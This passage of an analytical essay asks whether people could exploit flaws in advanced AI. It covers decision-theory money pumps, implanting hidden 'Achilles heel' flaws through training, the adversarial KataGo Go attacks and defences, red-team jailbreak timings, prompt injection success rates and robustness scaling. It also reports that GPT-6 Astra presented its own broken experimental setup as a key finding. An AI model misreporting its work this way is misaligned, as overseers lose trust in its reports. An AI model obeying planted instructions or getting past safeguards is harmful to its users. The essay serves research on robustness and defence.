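These two values always add up to $2, so whatever *p* is, at least one box seems to be worth $1 or more. If *p* is 0.5, each seems to be worth $1. If *p* is 0.9, A seems to be worth −$0.60 and B $2.60. The agent therefore plays and takes the box that seems better. But the predictor foresaw this choice, so that box contains the bill. After 1,000 rounds the agent has lost $1,000, even though it expected to gain at least $1 in each round.

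The agent is right that its choice can't change what is already in the boxes, but it ignores that its choice is excellent evidence of what the predictor put there. Evidential decision theory tells an agent to choose the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. An agent following that theory would see that either box will cost it a dollar, and would refuse to play.

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Casper took the game from Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021). In the paper's main version, a seller charges $1 for a box and puts $3 in each box that she expects the buyer not to choose. Her predictions are right 75 percent of the time, so the box the buyer chooses contains money only a quarter of the time. On average, the box is worth 75 cents and the seller makes 25 cents.

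They show that any accuracy above one half is enough if the seller adjusts the prize. Suppose she is right 60 percent of the time and uses a prize of $2.25. The buyer thinks at least one box has an even chance of containing the prize and so is worth about $1.13. In fact, the chosen box contains the prize only 40 percent of the time and is worth 90 cents. People lose in a similar way at rock-paper-scissors. By October 2020, an online program that predicts their throws had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61 percent more often than it lost.

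### Would the trap work on a real AI?

An agent that strictly followed causal decision theory would keep playing even after noticing its losses, because the calculation favours playing for every value of *p*. Oesterheld and Conitzer add a step that makes the problem worse. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for a fee of 20 cents. The buyer knows that on Tuesday it will buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so it pays the fee. It would have lost nothing by refusing both offers, but on Monday it had no way to commit itself to refusing on Tuesday.

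An AI that could rewrite its own program could remove some of its exploitable flaws. Casper accepts that an agent using causal decision theory would choose to replace that theory before playing a game in which it could be exploited. He also accepts that most Achilles heels would not be stable if the AI built a successor, since the successor might not go through the training that implanted the flaw. This is a serious problem for the Achilles heel hypothesis, although an AI might find it harder to repair itself during a conflict.

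A trained AI might never acquire the flaw. According to Casper, an agent that learns only from the results it actually gets will tend towards evidential decision theory. In the box game, it would lose a dollar each time it played and learn to stop. An agent that also learns from what it would have won by choosing differently will tend towards causal decision theory. It would see $3 in the other box after every round and keep concluding that it should have switched.

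The buyer could also avoid exploitation by tossing a coin to choose a box. If the seller can't predict how the coin will land, the buyer wins $3 half the time and loses $1 half the time, for an average profit of $1 a round. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the seller could empty both boxes whenever she saw the buyer use a coin, though she would then need to watch the buyer closely as well as predict its choices.

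The game would be hard to set up in practice. An agent is easiest to predict when it is a program that uses no randomness and the predictor can run a copy of it. A country facing a rival's AI probably wouldn't have a copy. The AI would also have to obey the rules, and Casper admits that a sufficiently powerful agent might take the money instead of playing. He adds that people who could get an AI to give up resources through bad bets could usually get the same result by paying it.

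Another of Casper's examples, the St. Petersburg game, would be even harder to use. The player starts with $2 and tosses a coin repeatedly. Each head doubles the money, and the first tail ends the game. There is a one-half chance of leaving with $2, a one-quarter chance of leaving with $4, and so on, so the expected winnings are

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. An agent that cared only about average winnings would give up everything it owned for one turn. But it would also have to believe that somebody could pay any prize, however large. If the bank had about a billion dollars, a turn would be worth only about $31.

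An AI's developers are the people most able to implant a flaw in it, because doing so requires control over its design or training. Casper suggests that they could choose what feedback the AI learns from, or teach it with texts and exercises that favour a faulty kind of reasoning. A country worried about a rival's AI would have to tamper with the rival's training. Casper thinks that an AI could be cured of some of these flaws just by knowing about them, so whoever planted one would have to hide it from the AI. He says his own paper might help an AI cure itself.

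One reader of *Pitfalls for AI Systems via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Casper's LessWrong summary of the paper, wanted researchers to keep such puzzles secret as a last defence, but gave them only about a 0.1 percent chance of working. Another thought that an AI vulnerable to these puzzles would probably run into them without human help, and was more worried about AIs that the puzzles would hardly slow down.

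Casper may still be right that a superintelligence could have an Achilles heel. His examples make this believable, because an agent could follow causal decision theory for years without meeting a situation in which it failed. But they give people little they could use in a war.

### Must advanced AI become unexploitable?

Some writers, including Yudkowsky, have used money pumps to argue for nearly the opposite conclusion, that advanced AI will end up with consistent preferences that nobody can exploit. Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes. If it starts with an apple, then after three swaps it has the apple back and is three pence poorer. The argument is that developers put enormous effort into making AI competent, and an agent that loses money like this is not competent.

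The philosopher Adam Bales rejects this argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023). One of his reasons is that successful organisations can have circular preferences too. A company board might have three members, Alice, Bob and Carol. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member may be consistent, but by majority vote the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. In principle an outsider could exploit this to keep taking money from the company. Yet many boards decide by majority vote, and their companies survive fierce competition.

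Bales thinks a highly capable agent may remain exploitable because being unexploitable brings less benefit than it seems to. An adversary can exploit a circular preference only if it knows about the preference and controls the things the agent wants to trade. Making every choice consistent can also require an impossible amount of computation, and developers might gain more by using the same effort to improve the AI's knowledge of finance. An AI designing its successor would have a further reason to leave the flaw in place. To remove the circular preference among fruit and vegetables, it would have to give the successor a preference it did not share, and the successor might then spend resources on things the AI considered worthless.

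Bales therefore expects development to make AI less exploitable without making it completely unexploitable. He thinks the pressure to become less exploitable will be greatest in situations an AI is likely to meet, especially where exploitation is a serious risk. War is an obvious example, so a military AI would probably have its fewest flaws there, which makes his conclusion less encouraging for people resisting an AI. The remaining flaws would mostly be in situations nobody had thought to prepare it for.

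He also points out that people seldom exploit one another through circular preferences. Fraudsters give their victims false information, skilled investors profit from knowing more about the stock market than others do, and strong countries threaten weak ones. All these methods would work against an agent whose preferences were perfectly consistent. People looking for an AI's weaknesses would probably do better to study what it fails to notice or wrongly believes.

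## Superhuman game players that people could and could not beat

The best-studied case of a very capable program failing to notice something is KataGo, a superhuman player of the board game Go. KataGo loses almost every game to an attacking program that Wang and colleagues trained in 2022, even though amateurs can beat that program.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and an opponent who fills the last empty point next to a group captures it, removing all its stones from the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

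KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. For each position, its neural network estimates which moves are promising and how likely KataGo is to win. KataGo then searches by following the promising moves several steps ahead and evaluating the positions they lead to. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human when it uses more than 128 visits.

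### How the attacker learned

The attacker trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, which did not learn from its losses. It could get the output of KataGo's network for any position but had no access to the network's weights. It used these outputs to predict KataGo's replies when planning its own moves.

The attacker's own network started with random weights and at first lost almost every game. To give it a chance to learn, the researchers first matched it against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved to a stronger one each time it was winning more than half its games. Once it could beat the strongest version playing without search, they gave that version more and more search.

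The first attacker this process produced won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker left a few stones scattered around an area that KataGo dominated, and KataGo passed because it estimated that it was far ahead. But under the rules used for computer Go, KataGo got no points for territory where the attacker still had stones, so it lost. The attacker won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search.

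A Go player might fairly call that a technicality. The researchers fixed the flaw by forbidding KataGo to pass too early, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 of its test games. But when they trained a new attacker against the corrected program, the new attacker found a much more serious flaw.

Training the second attacker took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one V100, a chip commonly used for AI. KataGo's training had taken at least 15,900 such days, so the attacker needed about 14 percent as much computation. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, later gave a higher figure for KataGo's training, which lowers the share to 10 percent. An earlier version of the attacker, trained for about half as long, won 94 percent of its games against the corrected program.

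### The circular trick

The attacker starts by placing a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join up into a ring. The attacker then builds a wall around the ring, often over more than a hundred moves. KataGo could easily save its ring, for example by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere. Eventually the attacker fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures all of it, and KataGo loses too many stones to recover.

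In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90 percent before the tenth move. The attacker began its outer wall at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with a simple move that a player with a few months' experience might have found. In most of KataGo's defeats, its estimated chance of winning was above 99 percent for most of the game, and often fell only one move before it lost the ring.

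The researchers also tested whether the ring itself was causing KataGo's errors. They took positions containing a ring and changed the colour of one or two stones to break it. This made almost no difference to the game, since the same groups were safe and the best moves were the same. But many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered positions completely differently. KataGo therefore had a specific flaw in how it evaluated rings, and wasn't just failing at unusual play in general.

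More search helped, but not enough.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58 to 84 percent. Ten million visits would take more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer. The researchers also took five games KataGo had lost and gave it a billion visits at the last move where it could still have won. It chose a losing move in all five.

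This is a very large gap between average-case performance (how well a system does on ordinary inputs) and worst-case performance (how well it does on inputs chosen to make it fail). The attacker was otherwise a weak player. A team member who was new to Go beat it, and it played over 2,300 games on a public Go server and settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank.

### People who learned the trick

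Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then used the trick without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the server's top-ranked KataGo program, which someone outside the team ran. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would beat practically any opponent, human or machine.

Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program. An attack is said to transfer when it works against a system other than the one it was developed on. The attacking program transferred poorly, winning 6 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against a third program, ELF OpenGo, probably in part because it still predicted their moves as if they were KataGo. People did better because they understood the idea and could adapt it. Other players used it to beat several more top programs,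 including FineArt, which belongs to Tencent and is not public. So people can sometimes attack a system they don't have by using a flaw they found in a similar one.

But people learned the trick from Wang and colleagues' program, which found it after about a million training games. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts had trained with it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before. Pelrine carried out the attack without a computer's help, but he probably would never have thought of it on his own.

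### Three attempts to fix the flaw

Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to defend KataGo against the trick and trained new attackers against each.

The first was adversarial training, in which a system is trained on attacks against it so that it learns to withstand them. KataGo's creator, David Wu, had begun this in December 2022. He started a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions in which a circular attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker was losing all 50 of its test games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But after further training against the improved KataGo, the attacker won 47 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, still using rings but building them slightly differently.

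Wu continued the training, and Tseng and colleagues attacked the versions of December 2023 and May 2024. They found new circular attacks and a different kind of attack, which they called the gift attack. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, predicting that it can capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, and a group that KataGo had evaluated as dead survives. The network's input includes which moves this rule forbids, and the exchange would have gained KataGo nothing even without the rule.

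For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker until KataGo stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo soon learned to win over 95 percent of games against the current attacker when given a moderate amount of search, and it could still beat the earlier ones. The attacks looked to humans like small variations on one theme, but KataGo did not generalise from one to the next.

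The third defence was a new kind of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu suspected that such a network learns a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program using a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough search it played at about the level of top humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

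New attackers beat all three defences:

| Program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training cost, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original circular attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New circular attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | The same | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New circular attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
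| | The same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Final attacker of the arms race | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | The same | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| | The same | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | New circular attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure looks very large because the vision transformer had only about a fortieth as much training as KataGo. The figure also includes the compute used to train the original attacker, which the researchers adapted to beat the vision transformer. The adaptation alone took less compute than training the vision transformer.

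The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that beat KataGo's May 2024 version took about 65 percent more computation to train than the original, and still won less often. The separately trained attacker took very little computation to train and won most of its games at 512 visits, where KataGo is already superhuman, but almost none at 4,096. Wang and colleagues thought that with much more adversarial training, exploiting KataGo might take too much computation to be practical, and none of the later results rule this out.

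People also found the defended program harder to beat. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, includes a game in which Pelrine beat the December 2023 version by hand, but KataGo was playing without search. According to the site, the method is difficult for people to learn and needs more precision as KataGo searches more.

Training KataGo to resist attacks also made it weaker in ordinary games. After nine rounds of the arms race, it lost 66 percent of its games against the undefended version when both used 4,096 visits. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. The researchers think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely, but they would need a way to produce them with much less computation.

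The vision transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks cause the weakness. KataGo's developer confirmed, in a discussion of the researchers' summary *Beyond the Board*, that the attack on the new program still relies on a ring. Even the original attacker, which had never played the new program, won 2.5 percent of its games against it at 512 visits. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tried a mixture of the two designs, which Tseng and colleagues describe as more robust than a similar convolutional network but still vulnerable. They now mainly suspect self-play, because a program that only plays itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots and so learns neither to attack rings nor to defend them.

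### A later match against the world's best player

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, lost the first of three games against KataGo in Seoul and won the other two. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, the organisers let him start each game with two extra stones, worth about 17 points. He also had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not think during his turns.

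Shin tried to protect the lead he started with, and his wins did not come from tricking KataGo into a blunder. In the second game he chose an opening that settled a large part of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up. He won that game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026), in the South Korean newspaper 서울신문, credits a strategy of avoiding fights and concentrating on territory.

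So we can't tell from the match whether KataGo still has its blind spot, but we can use it to gauge how much a head start is worth. With two extra stones, the best human player could compete with a superhuman program through ordinary good play. Pelrine, a much weaker player than Shin, had *given* a KataGo program nine stones and won, because he knew about a flaw. The comparison is rough, because he faced an older version that had no defence against the trick, but it suggests that a good exploit can be worth far more than a moderate material advantage while it works.

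### A program that people could not beat

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players build armies on a grid and try to capture each other's general. Each player sees only the cells near their own territory and makes a move every half second. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that was trained for seven days on four chips to play the game. Its network has only about 15 million weights, and the finished program ran on a laptop.

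The program played in the game's public rankings for two months without being changed. It won 946 of its 1,147 rated games, or 82.5 percent, and came first in all ten weekly rankings. Against people rated at least 100, a level few players reach, it won 110 games and lost 48.

The two strongest human players had many chances to find a weakness. Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as the best player ever, won 67 games and lost 189. Shimatetsu won 18 and lost 32. These totals include 15 games played against the same version shortly after the two months. Every game is public, so players could also study how others had won. If either player had found anything as effective as the circular trick, they would have started winning nearly all their games, and Mithraaaa would probably have won far more of those 256 games.

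Their 85 wins don't show that the program has a flaw. Players choose their moves at the same time, as in matching pennies, so even a perfect player would sometimes lose. The program's advantage over shimatetsu is also fairly uncertain, since a record of 32 to 18 is compatible with a true winning rate only slightly above one half.

Nobody has trained an attacker against this program, so it may have a flaw that people could use if they knew about it. KataGo was public for three years before anyone found the circular trick, and finding it took a program that played about a million games, while Mithraaaa played 256. Skilled Generals.io players never came out ahead by playing and adapting, but neither did Go players against KataGo until they learned the trick from a computer.

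Straka and colleagues' program may also be less likely to have the flaw. They trained it by self-play, the method that Tseng and colleagues suspect of causing KataGo's blind spot. But for play they used an average of the program's weights over roughly the last thousand rounds of training, which they think helps it remember how to deal with styles that it no longer meets in self-play. The averaged version beat the latest one in direct games, though those games tested its strength rather than its resistance to an attacker.

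### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Two earlier programs also faced large numbers of human opponents. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map. In August 2018 it lost both of its show matches against professional players. In April 2019, after much more training, it beat the reigning world champions, OG, two games to none.

OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4 percent of the 7,257 games, losing 42. Only 29 of 3,193 teams beat it. At least one of those teams must have won more than once, so a few people may have found methods that worked repeatedly. The program also played a restricted version of Dota 2, with 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. People might have found more weaknesses in the full game, which allows many more unusual combinations of characters.

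AlphaStar, an AI from Google DeepMind, played StarCraft II, a war game about building bases and armies. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, five games to none each. In January 2019 MaNa played a new version that could no longer watch the whole visible map at once. He repeatedly flew a few units to the edge of AlphaStar's base and pulled them back each time AlphaStar turned its army around to deal with them. This kept AlphaStar from attacking while he built a stronger army, and he won.

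This is the best example in this section of a person finding a flaw during a contest without a computer's help. MaNa had lost five games to earlier versions but had never played this new one. It had received less training than the versions that beat him, and it was not clearly superhuman.

Later in 2019 DeepMind anonymously entered an improved AlphaStar in the game's public rankings. It won 61 of 90 games and ranked above 99.8 percent of active players. DeepMind had trained it in a league of programs, some of which, as Straka and colleagues describe, were trained to find weaknesses in the others. Tseng and colleagues later tried a similar arms race with KataGo. The league helped make AlphaStar very strong, but it still lost almost a third of those games, many of them to some of the best players in the world, who could beat it without any special trick.

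| Program | Opponents | Record | Did anyone train an attacker against the finished program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo on a public server | Pelrine, using the circular trick | Lost 14 of 15 | Yes, against KataGo's network |
| Generals.io program, 2026 | Public rankings | Won 946 of 1,147 | No |
| OpenAI Five, 2019 | Public | Won 7,215 of 7,257 | No |
| AlphaStar, final version, 2019 | Public rankings | Won 61 of 90 | No |

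KataGo was the only one of these programs that lost most of its games, and the only one whose opponent had learned from a purpose-built attacker. One case can't prove that such an attacker would have beaten the others, but KataGo isn't the only strong program that has lost to this method. Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against a copy of the Go program AlphaZero, and it won 90 percent of games when the copy played without search and 65 percent when the copy searched with 800 visits.

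### How games differ from other conflicts

The attacker that beat KataGo lost almost every game at first and kept playing until something worked. Losing a game did no harm, and the researchers could practise so much only because they had a copy of KataGo. An attacker in a real conflict might get only a few attempts, and each failure could warn the other side.

KataGo also could not learn while it played, so it made the same mistake in game after game when it met the circular trick on the public server. Most people would have become suspicious after one or two defeats. When Wu trained KataGo on the trick, it learned to beat the original attacker within months. Tseng and colleagues suggest giving a program defences that update while an attacker is still learning, but they did not test this. The attacker might then have to find new tricks faster than the program can learn the old ones.

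The rules of a game are fixed and both sides know them, which helps an attacker because it's clear what winning means and which moves are possible. KataGo can't refuse to play a suspicious opponent, ask for advice or switch off the opponent's computer. A more general AI could do all of this, and might notice that an opponent was building rings for no obvious reason.

But fixed rules also help the defender. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because they expected it to be one of the easiest places to build a program without exploitable flaws. KataGo is far better than people at the game, an attacker can only place a stone or pass, and the program trained entirely against an opponent trying to beat it. The researchers argue that if robustness is this difficult in Go, it will probably be harder for systems that work in the open world, where an attacker has many more ways to interfere. That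 inference is reasonable for systems trained in a similar way, but less certain for an AI that learned from a wide range of human knowledge, which could have read about the circular trick before anyone tried it against that AI.

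## Flaws in general-purpose models, and whether scale removes them

KataGo only plays Go, while the models that might give somebody a decisive advantage read text, interpret images and operate computers. Researchers have found three main weaknesses in these general-purpose models. They fail on some inputs designed to mislead them, they sometimes follow instructions that outsiders planted in the material they read, and they do some tasks very well but similar ones badly.

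### Inputs designed to mislead

A few stickers on a road sign can make a driverless car misread it, though a human driver would have no trouble. The University of Edinburgh's *Why AI is still a fragile and vulnerable technology* gives this example, and another in which a pair of coloured spectacles defeats a facial recognition system. Researchers call such inputs adversarial. According to the article, altering a handful of a large model's weights can also plant a very specific fault that is almost impossible to detect, and a company that builds a product on that model inherits the fault.

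Chatbots have a similar weakness. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, but an input called a jailbreak can get a model to answer anyway. AISI has a red team, a group of experts who simulate attacks, and records how long the team takes to break each model's safeguards. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), written by the team's leader, reported that the team had broken the safeguards of every leading model.

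However, the time needed to bypass safeguards rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months for some developers' models. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly found a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, though only for certain kinds of harmful request. UKTN (2025) reports that the strength of the safeguards varied between companies.

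According to Davies, experts needed about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but 10 minutes to get other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Davies attributes the improvement to engineering work on safeguards, not to the models becoming more intelligent.

In May 2026 the red team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours and obtained hacking tips, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). This is slightly less than the longest time Davies had reported five months earlier. The shorter time doesn't show that progress has stopped, because the figures concern different models and possibly different requests, and the red team may have improved.

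People also disagree about what counts as a successful jailbreak. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a researcher claimed to have bypassed its safeguards. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The company has an obvious interest in these judgements, but it is right that getting a model to repeat a public fact is much less serious than getting it to help with an attack.

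Jailbreaks would be of limited use to people resisting an AI. A jailbreak makes a model help the person talking to it, and the red team had hours to talk to each model. A country at war with a rival's AI might never get to send it a message. Jailbreaks would probably be more useful against copies of an AI that deal with the public, or against an open-weight model people could study on their own machines.

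### Instructions planted by outsiders

If you ask an AI assistant to summarise a restaurant's web page, and the owner has hidden an instruction in the page for AI assistants to praise the soup, the assistant may praise it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It is possible because the model receives your request and the web page as one stream of text and has to work out which parts to obey.

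How often attacks on a model succeed depends heavily on what the model is doing. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. All 200 attempts failed when the model was writing code in a restricted environment. When it was operating a computer through the screen, as a person does, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases, or 57.1 percent with Anthropic's additional safeguards.

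These numbers suggest that the model's weakness was concentrated in certain situations. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be

1 − 0.822^10 ≈ 86 percent,

and 200 attempts would practically always be enough. In fact, the model still withstood all 200 attempts in about a fifth of cases. So an attacker who fails a few times may do better by looking for a different situation than by trying again in the same one.

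Later models did better in some tests. According to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), which analysed Anthropic's June report on Fable 5, attacks on the model while it was writing code had a success rate of 0.41 percent, compared with 2.09 percent for the older Opus 4.8. Attackers in this test could adapt their methods and had 200 attempts in each situation. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, had the best result so far on a prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan. But across all its tests of malicious attacks on agents, Anthropic found Mythos 5 broadly comparable to two earlier models.

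A defence may also test well because the attacks used against it were weak. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. According to the original papers, attacks almost never succeeded against most of these defences. The researchers designed new attacks for each defence, and these succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

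Planted instructions would probably be more useful than jailbreaks for resisting an AI, because an attacker only has to put text where the AI will read it and does not need to talk to the AI or have a copy of it. An AI planning a war would have to read a lot of material written by its enemies, such as intercepted messages and news reports. But its developers would expect this and could have a separate system check everything it read.

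### Uneven ability

A model with uneven ability might prove a new theorem but draw an unreadable chart. Epoch AI looks for such gaps by giving models tasks from its own work, including graphic design and research planning, and grading the results as it would grade an employee's.

In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models in this way. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings.

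They also preferred their own output to better work by people. An AI that overrates its own work is less likely to notice and correct its mistakes, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to exploit its flaws.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes some failures from an earlier round in October. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's house style to copy, but drew a chart cluttered with far too much information. Most people who noticed a fifth of their data missing would check their experimental setup first, so GPT-6 Astra's mistake fits the definition of a flaw quite well.

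A similar weakness appeared in Mythos 5.2 during an exercise with teams of scientists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". For example, it overestimated how original a small variation on existing work was. Yet most participants said that without the model they could not have completed their task in the 16 hours allowed.

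Comparisons between models also show unevenness. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives GPT-6 Astra a record score of 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, November 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a set of 206 professional tasks but also called it bad at software engineering. These gaps would be of little use to people resisting an AI, because a model can be worse at programming than its competitors and still be better than nearly every human programmer.

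### How quickly a gap can close

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a test meant to measure abilities that models lacked. It puts an AI into small interactive environments without telling it the rules or the goal, so the AI has to work them out by experiment. People could solve every environment. The best models at the time scored under 1 percent, but eight months later one model scored 100 percent.

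| Date | Model | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Best models | Under 1% | Not tested |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | Not applicable |

The set-up is the software that connects the model to the test. In the standard version, the model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes September's 99.9 percent result mainly to the other set-up, which OpenAI supplied. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) makes the same point about November's perfect score.

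The large difference between the set-ups is bad news for people looking for a lasting weakness, even if the models are weaker than their best scores suggest. GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points without any change to its weights, so much of its apparent weakness came from the software around it, which developers can rewrite much faster than they can train a new model. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79 percent on the standard set-up, so the rise does not depend entirely on special software.

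Other gaps have closed about as quickly. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty. In a yearly competition on ARC-AGI-2, an older set of visual puzzles, the winning score rose from 24 percent in 2025 to 91 percent in 2026. Epoch AI dropped a simple charting task from its October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt.

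Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI, was impressed by GPT-6 Astra's result, but in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he calls the robustness of its new abilities the key question and expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Epoch AI's November results support him. Fast progress on puzzles with a clear score doesn't show that judgement will improve as fast, because good judgement is much harder to reward in training. Even so, a resistance plan that relied on something models could not do in December 2026 might be out of date within a few months.

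### Does scale remove flaws?

Developers can increase an AI's cognitive scale by making the model larger or letting it think for longer. They can also spend more computation on adversarial training. These methods have different effects on the weaknesses that attackers exploit.

A larger or more capable model is not automatically harder to attack. Davies compared models' scores on capability tests with their resistance to jailbreaks and found that capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance (*R*² = 0.097). This comparison can't isolate the effect of size, because companies also differ in how much work they put into safeguards.

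Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied size more directly in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They trained families of similar models, ranging from a few million to more than ten billion weights, on simple classification tasks such as recognising spam. Without training against attacks, the larger models were not consistently more robust than the smaller ones.

Adversarial training helped, and larger models needed fewer examples of attacks to learn from. But each example takes more computation in a larger model, and the total computation needed to reach a given level of robustness rose with model size. Attackers also did steadily better as they used more computation. In all the models studied, extra computation helped attackers more than defenders. But the balance shifted towards defenders as models grew, and the researchers thought defenders might eventually gain the advantage.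 The models of 2026 are far larger than any in the experiment, so they may already have passed that point, but nobody has shown this.

Even unlimited adversarial training might leave some errors. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained programs to recognise small pictures of things like cats and lorries. Their best program was right about 74 percent of the time when an attacker made tiny changes to the pictures. They predicted from the effect of adding computation that this accuracy would level off at about 90 percent.

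In a small test, people also got only about 90 percent of such pictures right, because some of the changes had made the original object unrecognisable. Humans would therefore make the last 10 percent of errors too, so those errors would not count as a flaw in the program. If the prediction is correct, enough computation could remove the exploitable weakness in this task, although the program would still make some errors. The researchers thought it would be impractical to get much closer to 90 percent by scaling alone, though, and recognising a small picture is far simpler than running a war.

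Giving a model more time to think looks more promising. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI attacked two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying how long the models reasoned. In many tests, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, even though the models had no extra training against the attacks. Important exceptions included requests where the rules about what the model should do were ambiguous.

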